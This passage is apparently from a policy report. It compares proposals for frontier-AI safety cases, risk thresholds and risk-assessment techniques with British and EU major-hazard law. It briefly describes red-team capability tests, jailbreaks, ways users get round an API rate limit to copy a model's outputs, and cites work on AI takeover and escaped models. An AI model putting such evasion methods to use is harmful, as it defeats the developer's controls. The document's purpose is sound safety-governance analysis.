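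An inability argument starts with a red team, a group that looks for ways users or the AI system itself could cause harm. Testing a harmful act directly would often be dangerous, so the team designs safer "proxy tasks". A model that fails these tasks should also be unable to carry out the harmful act. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on examples of people completing the tasks, to draw out any hidden ability. If the model still fails, the developer must show that fine-tuning was a reliable test, that the model will not gain the ability after release, and that the red team was about as good at finding dangerous strategies as real attackers.

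The claim about the red team is hard to prove because no team will think of everything. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers leave a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of each task and showing that it fails well short of the dangerous level. They rate capability tests as practical and potentially strong evidence, but weak for more advanced systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

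Offshore operators cannot use an inability argument, because oil and gas are flammable. Their safety cases are closer to control arguments, since they show that the operator controls the danger. The closest match to an inability argument in major-hazard law is the Seveso provision for excluding a substance that cannot in practice cause a major accident.

A developer that proves that its model lacks dangerous capabilities does not have to show that it can manage them. Once a model has such capabilities, the developer needs the kind of safety case that offshore operators write. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the methods for supporting such a case were not yet well established.

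### A worked argument about cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues built their example from claims, arguments and evidence. They put a broad claim at the top and broke it down into claims specific enough to test. The outline below shows one branch of their tree, simplified.

- The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed.
  - It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks.
    - It cannot make a technical non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
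      - It does not bring the non-expert up to the apprentice's level on two sets of test tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.
        - The test results show this, and independent reviewers have checked them.
        - The evaluators drew out the model's full relevant ability.
      - The tasks and pass marks are good indicators of real attacks, according to experiments and experts.
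    - The developer has chosen suitable threat scenarios, including the easiest ones.
  - It poses no unacceptable risk through novel attacks.
    - The developer monitors for new threats, will revise the case if it finds one, and can take the model offline quickly.

The test tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a hidden string of text in a target system. A computer can score them, because the model either finds the string or does not. Evaluators can let the model work alone, give it hints, or measure how much it helps human participants.

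Two kinds of inference connect the levels of the tree. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by dividing cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks, and works only if the parts cover everything that matters. Substitution replaces a claim about the real world with one about a test, and works only if the test represents real conditions. Goemans and colleagues include these assumptions in the tree as side claims so that reviewers can challenge them.

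Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly. A hostile government might have better data for fine-tuning than the evaluators. Harm from a novel attack might spread faster than the developer can respond, and the developer would have strong incentives not to withdraw a profitable model. For several of these problems, they leave the remedy to whoever writes a full safety case.

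Choosing the easiest scenarios assumes that a model too weak to help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This is reasonable when the concern is attackers' skill, but less so when it is the scale of attacks, since a model might let already skilled attackers attack far more often. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and call for a method that covers larger and more frequent attacks. They also treat each claim as either true or false, although in practice a developer would be more confident in some claims than others.

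The template contains no results for an actual model, so it shows how to organise a safety case but not that any system is safe. For novel attacks, its argument depends on the developer's monitoring and emergency plans as well as the model's inability to cause harm, because nobody can test a model on an attack that nobody has imagined. An offshore case similarly depends partly on the operator's management system.

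### Safety cases or specific rules?

Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator might first require developers to submit safety cases for information only, with no power to penalise developers or restrict deployment. It could later use the cases to decide whether developers had complied with a duty to manage risk. After an accident, a safety case could also help to show whether a developer had been negligent.

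The alternative for judging compliance is to prescribe particular tests or safeguards. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches as follows:

| Issue | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | May go out of date and be slow to change | Developers can adapt their methods to each system |
| Innovation | Little reason to go beyond the rules | Room to develop better safety practices |
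| Responsibility | Regulator must identify adequate measures | Developer must identify and justify them |
| Transparency | Usually public and fairly short | May be long, technical and partly confidential |
| Consistency | Regulator can apply the same test to everyone | Outcome depends more on the regulator's judgement |
| Cost to developer | Often lower, unless the rules require wasteful measures | Often higher, with less legal certainty |
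| Gaming | Developers may exploit loopholes | Weak cases may pass a subjective review |
| Industry influence | Companies may lobby over the rules | Regulator may favour companies or depend on their expertise |
| Cost to regulator | Higher when writing and updating rules | Higher when reviewing each case |

They considered safety cases preferable where experts do not know which precise measures work, rules are hard to change, and developers know much more than regulators. High risk also favours safety cases, as does a small number of developers with enough money to bear the cost. They judged that most of these conditions were likely to hold for frontier AI in 2024. They were less sure whether the number of developers would stay small, and how high the risk was, because experts disagreed about the risk.

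Developers know more than regulators, which is a good reason to let them choose the safety measures but also makes it harder for a regulator to recognise a bad argument. Buhl and colleagues accept that errors and confirmation bias can undermine safety cases when there is no capable reviewer. They advise regulators not to rely heavily on safety cases until they have the necessary expertise, and suggest that provisional review bodies could start by giving advice and later take on the power to decide.

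The offshore regime began in easier conditions, because engineers already understood the equipment and HSE had experience of similar reports from chemical sites. This shared knowledge was the basis for letting operators choose their own methods. Buhl and colleagues recommend giving AI developers similar freedom, partly because such knowledge does not yet exist. The lack of knowledge is a sound reason not to write weak rules into law, but it does not show that developers can write convincing safety cases. Buhl and colleagues reply that a developer should not deploy a sufficiently advanced system if nobody can produce an adequate case for it.

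*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, while regulators and third parties closely supervise how developers comply. It adds that governments should urgently build up their regulators' expertise, and that the requirements should probably become more specific as knowledge improves.

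British offshore law moved in the opposite direction after Piper Alpha, when Lord Cullen recommended replacing detailed prescriptions with goals. The two positions are compatible because Cullen was replacing existing rules, while Schuett and colleagues are writing about an industry whose safety practices are still new. They assume, among other things, that developers are best placed to improve those practices and that regulators can judge a company's measures better than they can write detailed rules. They accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong. To combine the approaches, Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could learn from the safety cases of the most advanced systems and turn the best practices into rules for later systems of similar capability.

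### How close is the AI version to the offshore original?

Buhl and colleagues say that a regulator must approve a petrochemical safety case before licensing a company to build or operate the installation. This is correct about operating offshore platforms, which regulation 17 of the 2015 regulations allows only after the regulator has accepted the safety case.

It is wrong about construction, because regulation 15 lets the authority comment on the design but does not make the operator wait for approval. Acceptance is also separate from licensing. The licensee already holds its licence when it appoints the operator, and another body, the Oil and Gas Authority, handles consents for development and production.

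The statement does not hold for onshore chemical sites, because COMAH does not make operation depend on approval of the safety report. An AI law based on COMAH would let a developer with a mediocre safety case release its model unless the regulator found its safety measures bad enough to prohibit the release. Under the offshore model, the developer would have to wait until it had convinced the regulator.

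The table compares the AI proposals with the offshore regime on six features.

| Feature | Offshore regulations | AI proposals | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty holder | Operator of a production installation; owner of any other | Developer of the system | Close for models on the developer's own servers |
| Acceptance | Competent authority | Regulator, industry committee or company management, depending on the proposal | Partial |
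| Verification | Compulsory independent verifier for critical elements | Outside reviewers, auditors or red teams | Partial |
| Workforce | Consultation of safety representatives | No duty to consult staff | Absent |
| Revision | Five-yearly review; authority must accept material changes | Regular updates, and updates after new events or discoveries | Close on triggers, weaker on legal effect |
| Stages covered | Design, operation and dismantling | Mainly deployment | Partial |

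A company that runs a model on its own servers resembles an offshore operator because it can monitor the system and shut it down. The resemblance ends if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, because other people can then run copies that the company cannot recall. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for such a release may need more foresight and a more comprehensive risk assessment, but the extra analysis would not let the company monitor those copies or shut them down.

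The most important difference is who accepts the safety case. Wasil and colleagues want developers to satisfy a regulator, which is close to the offshore regime. Clymer and colleagues allow the evaluator to be a regulator or an industry committee. Buhl and colleagues also propose a voluntary version, in which one team in the company writes the case, another reviews it and senior managers decide. This may improve the company's decisions, but the offshore equivalent would be an oil company accepting its own safety case.

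The offshore verifier does a narrow technical job throughout the installation's life. Operators must refer material changes in the safety case to the verifier for comment and give the verifier enough authority to do the work. Buhl and colleagues would welcome outside reviewers but do not consider them a precondition for using safety cases. Goemans and colleagues ask for independent review of the tests, the closest equivalent to the verifier's work.

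Clymer and colleagues go further than offshore law by proposing that outside experts write a "risk case" that argues against the developer. They want regulators to fund this work so that it receives at least as much expert effort as the safety case. They took the idea from critics of existing safety cases, who found that reviewers can miss what the author leaves out.

None of the recommendations in these papers gives employees a right to be heard on the safety case. This may be because different people are at risk. Oil & Gas UK describes the primary aim of the 2015 regulations as reducing major-accident risks to the offshore workforce, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company. But employees may know that a company does not follow its written procedures, which is a reason to consult them at AI companies too. The closest recommendation is Wasil and colleagues'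 assessments of safety culture, which could include staff interviews and surveys. Offshore companies must also address safety culture in the accident prevention policy that *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require.

The AI proposals call for more frequent revision than offshore law. Buhl and colleagues would have developers update the case at regular intervals and after events such as a new jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards. Goemans and colleagues would also have them update it when the wider threat from attackers changes. These triggers suit AI because a discovery made elsewhere can change a model's risks within days. However, both papers leave the update to the developer, while an offshore operator must get the authority to accept a material change. Clymer and colleagues propose a stronger check, with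 auditors who monitor whether the case still holds and revoke the system's certification if it does not.

The AI papers concentrate on deployment, although Clymer and colleagues also cover use inside the company, and all of them acknowledge that earlier decisions may matter. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to sketch the safety case while planning a training run and build it up during development. Like the offshore design notification, this could reveal problems while they are still easy to fix. But the offshore authority sees the design and can comment on it, whereas an AI developer could follow this advice without showing its sketch to anyone outside the company.

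## Which risk limits and process-safety methods did AI proposals take?

A safety case needs a definition of "safe enough" and a way to check whether a system meets it. AI researchers took numerical risk limits mostly from nuclear power, aviation and shipping, and techniques for analysing accidents mostly from a general international standard. Chemical and offshore safety contributed less, although several of the ideas draw on HSE's approach to risk.

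### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, describes two kinds of limit a developer can set, one on risk and the other on capability. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, it might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards. The paper proposes using training computation only to identify models that deserve a closer look.

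Most industries use risk thresholds directly. A company estimates the risk of an activity, compares the estimate with the limit, and adds safety measures if the estimate is too high. US aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

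Koessler and colleagues reviewed risk limits in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping, and the transport and storage of hazardous materials. The last area is close to Seveso's subject, but they wanted to know how regulators choose the numbers rather than what duties regulators place on operators.

"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that AI companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. To set a capability threshold, a company builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm, then estimates the capability level at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold. The risk threshold should inform the choice of capability threshold but not determine it, at least until risk estimates become more reliable.

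They prefer this indirect route because nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI well. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and about weak points in society. Capability tests give much less uncertain results, but a company that relies on them alone could misplace its thresholds. For example, it could be strict about cyberattacks and lax about biological weapons without noticing, because the two capabilities have no common unit. Limits stated in expected deaths or economic damage would reveal the difference.

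A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies split a risk into steps and ask different experts about each. One expert might estimate the chance that an attacker obtains a pathogen, and another the chance that the attacker manages to release it. This makes it harder for any one expert to steer the result, although whoever combines the answers still chooses which steps to include.

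Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators could not settle the question by copying a limit from another industry or country, because existing limits differ too much. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

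### How much of ALARP did the proposals keep?

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out the British approach, which sorts risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions. Risks in the middle band are tolerable, but the duty holder must reduce them as low as reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable. For an individual, the tolerable band runs from a 1 in a million chance of death per year to 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. HSE still presented the document as its decision-making process in July 2024.

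HSE says these upper limits "rarely bite", partly because most British industries do much better. Inspectors first expect the duty holder to follow recognised good practice, whatever the estimated risk. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, operators with tolerable risks then had to say what more they could do to reduce the risk and why they had not done it. The operator had to adopt any reasonable measure unless it could show gross disproportion.

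Koessler and colleagues describe this arrangement, including the gross-disproportion test, as a common way of combining two risk thresholds. They do not recommend it for AI, and they note complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. They also describe allowing for cost in a different way, by setting a looser limit where safety measures are expensive. Under ALARP, an operator can omit a particular measure because of its expense, but the upper limit does not change.

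Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, left ALARP out of their recommended techniques because they considered it similar to risk matrices, which are more common. A risk matrix is a grid that ranks risks by likelihood and severity, which helps a company decide which to deal with first. A company uses ALARP instead to judge whether it has done enough about a risk it already knows about.

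Other proposals contain only the upper limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers define a level of risk they will not exceed and adopt the safeguards needed to stay below it. A British operator that had done the same would still have to look for further ways to reduce risk. The AI proposals therefore adopted the upper limit, which seldom determines what a British operator must do, and mostly omitted the continuing duty to improve.

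The gross-disproportion test would be hard to apply to AI because the result depends heavily on the estimated chance of an accident. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, and a new safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would save an average of 0.005 lives a year. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is £8,250 a year. Its guidance mentions 10 as a suggested upper value for the ratio of cost to benefit, so the developer would have to pay up to £82,500 a year for the safeguard. If the chance of the accident were really 1 in 1,000 per year, that limit would be £8.25 million a year.

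With estimates as unreliable as Koessler and colleagues describe, a developer could not tell which figure was right. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* adds that the judgement should reflect the possibility of many people dying at once, which favours spending more but does not settle the amount. British inspectors would normally fall back on good practice, but HSE recognises that this may not exist for new or poorly studied hazards, and frontier AI is such a hazard.

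### A limit of one in 10 million

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a numerical risk limit. Under this limit, a model's risk is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) or more per year. They offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that a safety case with this content would be sound.

The closest British figure is from HSE, which proposes that the risk from one major industrial site is intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people in a single event is expected there more often than once in 5,000 years. The figure goes back to a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk remaining after improvements to be just tolerable.

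Comparing the two limits means extending HSE's figure from 50 deaths to 1,000. HSE's COMAH guidance assumes that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, so that an accident twice as deadly must be half as frequent. (On a graph of frequency against deaths with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with a slope of −1.) The limit for 1,000 or more deaths is then:

1/5,000 × 50/1,000 = 1/100,000, or 10⁻⁵ per year

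The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is therefore 100 times stricter than HSE's limit for one site. It equals the top of HSE's broadly acceptable band, which the COMAH guidance assumes to be one-hundredth of the intolerable level.

The comparison depends on the assumed slope. If a regulator especially averse to large accidents made the tolerable frequency fall with the square of the number of deaths, the limit for 1,000 deaths would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, only five times looser than the AI limit. HSE's guidance moved away from this kind of extra weighting after research questioned it.

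The AI limit also stays the same however many people die. On HSE's assumption, the tolerable frequency would fall to 10⁻⁷ at 100,000 deaths and 10⁻⁸ at a million, so the AI limit is looser for the very largest events. This comparison stretches HSE's criterion far beyond its purpose, since HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam.

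Buhl and colleagues' limit applies to one AI system, so the total risk grows with the number of systems. If *n* models each just meet the limit and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one such event in a year is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ ≈ n × 10⁻⁷

| Models at the limit | Chance per year of an event with 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1 million |
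| 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

At 100 models, the combined risk equals HSE's extended limit for a single site. The total would be somewhat lower if one event could involve several models.

The risks from chemical sites add up in the same way, and HSE's criterion does not cap the national total. But an accident at one site mainly threatens the people nearby, whereas one person could be at risk from every widely available model. HSE also applies its figure to everything one company controls at one location, so a company cannot increase its allowance by dividing a site into smaller plants. A limit for each model would give a developer a new allowance with every model it released.

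A regulator could avoid this by setting one limit for all of a company's models together, or for the whole industry. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar change in US rules for rocket launches, which once limited the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each, and later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an industry with 100 models had a limit of 10⁻⁷, each model's share would be 10⁻⁹ on average.

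Koessler and colleagues also warn that if regulators let companies count competitors' expected models as part of the existing risk to which a new model adds, each company can justify reckless behaviour by pointing to the others.

No developer could confirm a limit of 10⁻⁷ from experience, because it would take about 30 million model-years of accident-free operation to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below the limit. Buhl and colleagues' sketch avoids this problem with an inability argument, in which the developer still has to prove that the limit is met but uses capability tests as the evidence.

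### Ten techniques for AI companies

Koessler and Schuett started their review with IEC 31010:2019, an international standard on risk-assessment techniques, and added methods from other industries. Of more than 100 techniques, they selected ten for assessing catastrophic risks.

| Technique | What the company does | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Describes possible futures and looks for the risks in each | Recommended |
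| Fishbone method | Works backwards from a harm to its causes by repeatedly asking why | Recommended |
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sorts known risks into categories to reveal gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Causal mapping | Draws how causes and consequences affect one another | Recommended |
| Delphi technique | Collects anonymous expert forecasts over several rounds | Strongly recommended |
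| Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how one event would change the likelihood of others | Encouraged |
| Bow-tie analysis | Maps the causes, consequences and controls of one event | Recommended |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Looks for ways in which a system's controls could fail to keep it safe | Encouraged |
| Checklists | Gives staff set questions to answer before recurring decisions | Encouraged |
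| Risk matrices | Ranks risks by likelihood and severity | Strongly recommended |

They excluded methods that cover only business risks or neglect rare disasters, and many designed for hardware failures or human error in routine tasks. They preferred methods that can handle interacting causes and combine the knowledge of many people. They advise using several techniques together, both before training a model and before deploying it, but not as a substitute for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

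There is little evidence for some of these techniques. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of the Delphi technique's long-term accuracy, in which participants correctly predicted the outcome of 14 of 18 scenarios about the American mental health profession over 30 years. They found no empirical study of the accuracy of cross-impact analysis.

### A bow-tie for misuse

A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls stand between the causes and the event, and reactive controls between the event and the consequences.

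One of Koessler and Schuett's examples concerns an API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. The developer sets a rate limit, which caps how many requests a customer can make. The unwanted event is that users get round the limit. From left to right, the diagram contains:

- Causes: users open several accounts to get more access keys, steal keys from other users, or use one key on several devices at once.
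- Preventive controls: the developer checks users' identity, limits requests from each internet address, and restricts the number of devices per key.
- Event: users exceed the rate limit.
- Reactive controls: software raises an alert about unusual activity, staff review how the customer is using the model, and the developer suspends the account.
- Consequence: users collect enough of the model's answers to train another model on them.

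Drawing the diagram can reveal gaps in the controls. In this example, suspending an account stops further copying but does not recover the answers the user has already collected, so the harm depends largely on how quickly the developer notices. More detailed bow-ties also show what could weaken each control. For instance, a user could weaken a limit on each internet address by using many addresses.

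Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that the method assumes simple chains of cause and effect and may only record what people already know. Attackers could also use the diagram as a guide to the developer's defences. This gives AI companies a stronger reason to keep some of these diagrams secret than a chemical plant has when guarding against accidents such as leaking pipes.

### HAZOP and layers of protection

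Koessler and Schuett rejected two techniques that are common in the chemical industry. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team divides a process into parts and uses guide words such as "no" and "less" to consider how each part could depart from its intended operation. At an AI company, one part might be software that passes suspicious conversations to a human reviewer. The team would ask what happens if the software passes on none of them, or fewer than it should.

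Layers of protection analysis follows one path from a cause to an accident and estimates the chance that every safeguard along it fails. Suppose attackers make ten serious attempts a year to get help with a weapon, and three safeguards each stop nine attempts out of ten. If the safeguards fail independently, 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 attempts succeed per year, or one per century. If every trick that defeats the first safeguard also defeats the second, the three count as two, and one attempt succeeds every ten years.

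Koessler and Schuett's reason for excluding both was that they belong to a family of techniques for hardware reliability and may be too simple for catastrophic AI risks, in which many events interact. They excluded fault trees, event trees, and failure modes and effects analysis on similar grounds. (Clymer and colleagues nevertheless based their safety-case procedure on failure modes and effects analysis the following year.)

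The objection to HAZOP is convincing for the model itself. Developers train a model instead of designing its internal parts one by one, so a HAZOP team would have no detailed specification to compare it with. The objection is weaker for the software and staff around the model, whose tasks the developer does specify. Excluding layers of protection analysis also has a drawback, because the method requires a company to examine whether its safeguards are independent.

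Koessler and Schuett would reconsider their exclusion of hardware techniques if companies used one AI system to keep another in check, and of human-error techniques if staff had to oversee a dangerous system or its use. Buhl and colleagues' 2024 sketch comes close to meeting both conditions because it includes an AI assistant that monitors users and reports suspected violations to employees.

Researchers had applied some of these techniques to AI before. Koessler and Schuett cite Zendel and colleagues, who adapted HAZOP in 2015 to test computer vision, and Barrett and Baum, who used fault trees and event trees in 2017 to study how a superintelligent system might take control.

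More recent work on frontier AI has drawn mainly on other industries. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that established hazard analysis and safety engineering were still used comparatively little for frontier AI. As examples of emerging work, they cite the framework by Campos and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Wisakanto and colleagues on identifying and analysing risks, both of which adapted practices from nuclear power and aviation. These examples do not include HAZOP or layers of protection analysis, though either may have been applied elsewhere.

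### From a risk tolerance to safeguards

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues combine risk limits and process-safety methods in one process. They recommend probabilistic risk assessment, which uses event trees to follow the possible consequences of an initial failure and fault trees to work backwards from an accident to its causes. An AI developer would use the same principles to write step-by-step scenarios that lead from a model's capabilities to harm, and estimate the likelihood of each step.

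The developer starts by setting its risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and an amount of harm over a set period. Where harm is hard to measure, the developer can describe a scenario instead. Campos and colleagues give the example of a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This limit is hard to compare with HSE's limits because the severity of the damage is unspecified.

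The developer then turns the tolerance into two measurements. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model could be, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests they block. Once the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one. To choose the thresholds, a developer could ask a panel of experts which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by 10 percentage points.

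A simplified calculation shows how the numbers depend on one another. If *R* is the yearly risk without safeguards and *T* is the tolerance, the safeguards must remove at least this share of the risk:

1 − T/R

If the risk before safeguards is 10% and the tolerance is 1%, the safeguards must remove 90% of the risk. If a more capable model raises the risk to 20%, they must remove 95%. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks and often cannot improve them much. When the safeguards cannot be improved enough, the only way to stay within the tolerance is to limit the model's capabilities.

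Under this proposal, regulators would set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as the US aviation authority does for aircraft. Until then, developers would set and publish their own, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. They could do much of the work before training, including building the risk models, setting the thresholds and forecasting the safeguards needed. During training and before release, they would only have to measure the risk indicators and let red teams search for dangers the risk models missed.

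The framework also divides responsibility within the company. A named "risk owner" manages each risk, the board oversees senior managers' decisions, and an independent audit function can challenge those decisions. This resembles the attention to management in major-hazard law, but the company appoints all these people itself.

### Comparison with process safety management

The table compares OSHA's 14 elements of process safety management (PSM) with the ten techniques and the main components of the framework. "Taken" means that the AI version has the same basic purpose, whether or not the idea came from PSM.

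| PSM element | Nearest AI counterpart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employee participation | Staff contribute to risk maps and complete checklists, without a right to consultation | Adapted |
| Process safety information | Records of risk scenarios, methods and the experts involved | Adapted |
| Process hazard analysis | Risk-assessment techniques, risk models and red teams | Taken |
| Operating procedures | Checklists for recurring decisions | Adapted |
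| Training | None | Ignored |
| Contractors | Outside red teams need suitable expertise, but there is no check of contractors' safety records | Mostly ignored |
| Pre-startup safety review | Capability tests and red teaming before deployment | Taken |
| Mechanical integrity | Control indicators that show whether safeguards work | Adapted |
| Hot work permit | None | Ignored |
| Management of change | New assessments and updated bow-ties after changes | Adapted |
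| Incident investigation | Plans for responding to incidents, without a deadline for investigating them | Adapted |
| Emergency planning and response | Plans for emergencies such as a leaked or escaped model | Taken |
| Compliance audits | Independent audit function | Taken |
| Trade secrets | Confidentiality agreements with outside experts, who may still not receive sensitive information | Adapted, weaker |

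The proposals are strongest on risk analysis and decision review, and weakest on daily work. Part of the explanation is Koessler and Schuett's 2023 observation that AI companies seemed to have no routine tasks in which a mistake could cause a catastrophe. Chemical plants have many such tasks, which is why PSM covers written procedures, training, contractors and welding. Monitoring a dangerous model would also be such a task, and the people doing it would need procedures and training too.

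Even the AI proposals that closely match process-safety methods differ from them in content. For hazard analysis, OSHA's standard lists what-if analysis, checklists, HAZOP, failure modes and effects analysis, and fault trees, and allows an appropriate equivalent. Of these, Koessler and Schuett kept only checklists as a separate technique, and recommended them for judging whether a risk is acceptable.

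None of these proposals would make PSM a legal duty for AI companies, and the arXiv searches turned up no other that would. Under PSM itself, OSHA can cite an employer that neglects any of the 14 elements. Koessler and Schuett offer advice to companies, and Campos and colleagues offer a framework that developers can adopt voluntarily. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could one day make risk thresholds compulsory, but PSM sets no limit on risk.

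If PSM were the legal model, inspectors could check whether a company has trained its staff, analysed its hazards and investigated its incidents without first deciding whether a long safety argument is convincing. That could suit a regulator that does not yet have the expertise Buhl and colleagues consider necessary for relying on safety cases. But PSM would not require the company to show that the result is safe enough.

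## Have lawmakers and AI developers adopted the borrowed features?

By late 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted rules for frontier AI. The European rules come closest to a major-hazard regime, because a developer must justify in writing why a model's risks are acceptable and the regulator can restrict the model. Even under these rules, a developer can release a model without the regulator's acceptance, which an offshore operator needs to run a platform. Several AI companies have adopted the safety case voluntarily, but their own managers decide whether a case is good enough.

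### The European Union's model report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, describes one way to comply. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. Signing the Code is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies by other adequate means.

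Like a Seveso quantity, the computation threshold is easy to check, but it may catch too many models. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They asked for a quick way for providers to contest the presumption, similar to the Seveso provision for excluding substances.

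A signatory writes two main documents. Its framework describes how it assesses and limits systemic risks across all its models, as a Seveso operator's prevention policy does for a site. Its model report covers a particular model and is the closest equivalent of a Seveso safety report. Among other things, the model report must contain:

- a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
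- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- the results of relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
- the safeguards and their limitations

The first two items would form the core of a safety case, although the Code's rules on the report do not use that term.

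The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version with the justification without delay. The company must also confirm its framework at least two weeks before release and share it with the AI Office within five business days. That leaves the office about a week before release to read the framework, which describes the company's procedures but not the new model's test results. An offshore operator, by comparison, must submit its safety case six months before operation.

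The company also decides whether its risks are acceptable. It defines risk tiers, mainly in terms of capabilities, adds a safety margin, and may proceed only if the model passes. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must set the acceptable level in advance, which makes it harder to relax the limit just before a launch. A British operator has less freedom because the law sets the ALARP test. The Code contains no general duty to keep reducing a risk that is already acceptable. But it requires state-of-the-art methods for testing models and estimating risk, so its requirements should become stricter as the methods improve.

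The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act allow it to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and request that the provider add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This arrangement is closer to Seveso than to offshore law because the Commission can intervene but the provider does not have to wait for its approval.

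The Code is stricter than Seveso about revision. Seveso normally allows five years between reviews. Under the Code, a signatory must update its model report when it has reason to think the justification has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident or near miss. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, except for models that have not changed or that it will soon replace with a more capable one. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the justification, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Under offshore law, the authority would also have to accept the revision.

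Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to or safer than an existing one. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. The company selects the evaluators, just as an offshore operator selects its verifier. The Code protects employees from retaliation and gives them channels for raising concerns, but no right to be consulted on the model report. The public has less access to information than under Seveso. According to CSET, companies must publish summaries only when a model could pose more risk than those already on the market, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk.

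These similarities are not evidence that the drafters used Seveso. The recitals and first eight commitments of the AI Office's Code cite EU legislation and a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights, but they name no chemical, offshore or nuclear regime. EU product-safety law is a likelier source, because the idea of placing something on the market, and withdrawing or recalling it if it proves dangerous, comes from that law.

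### California, New York and Illinois

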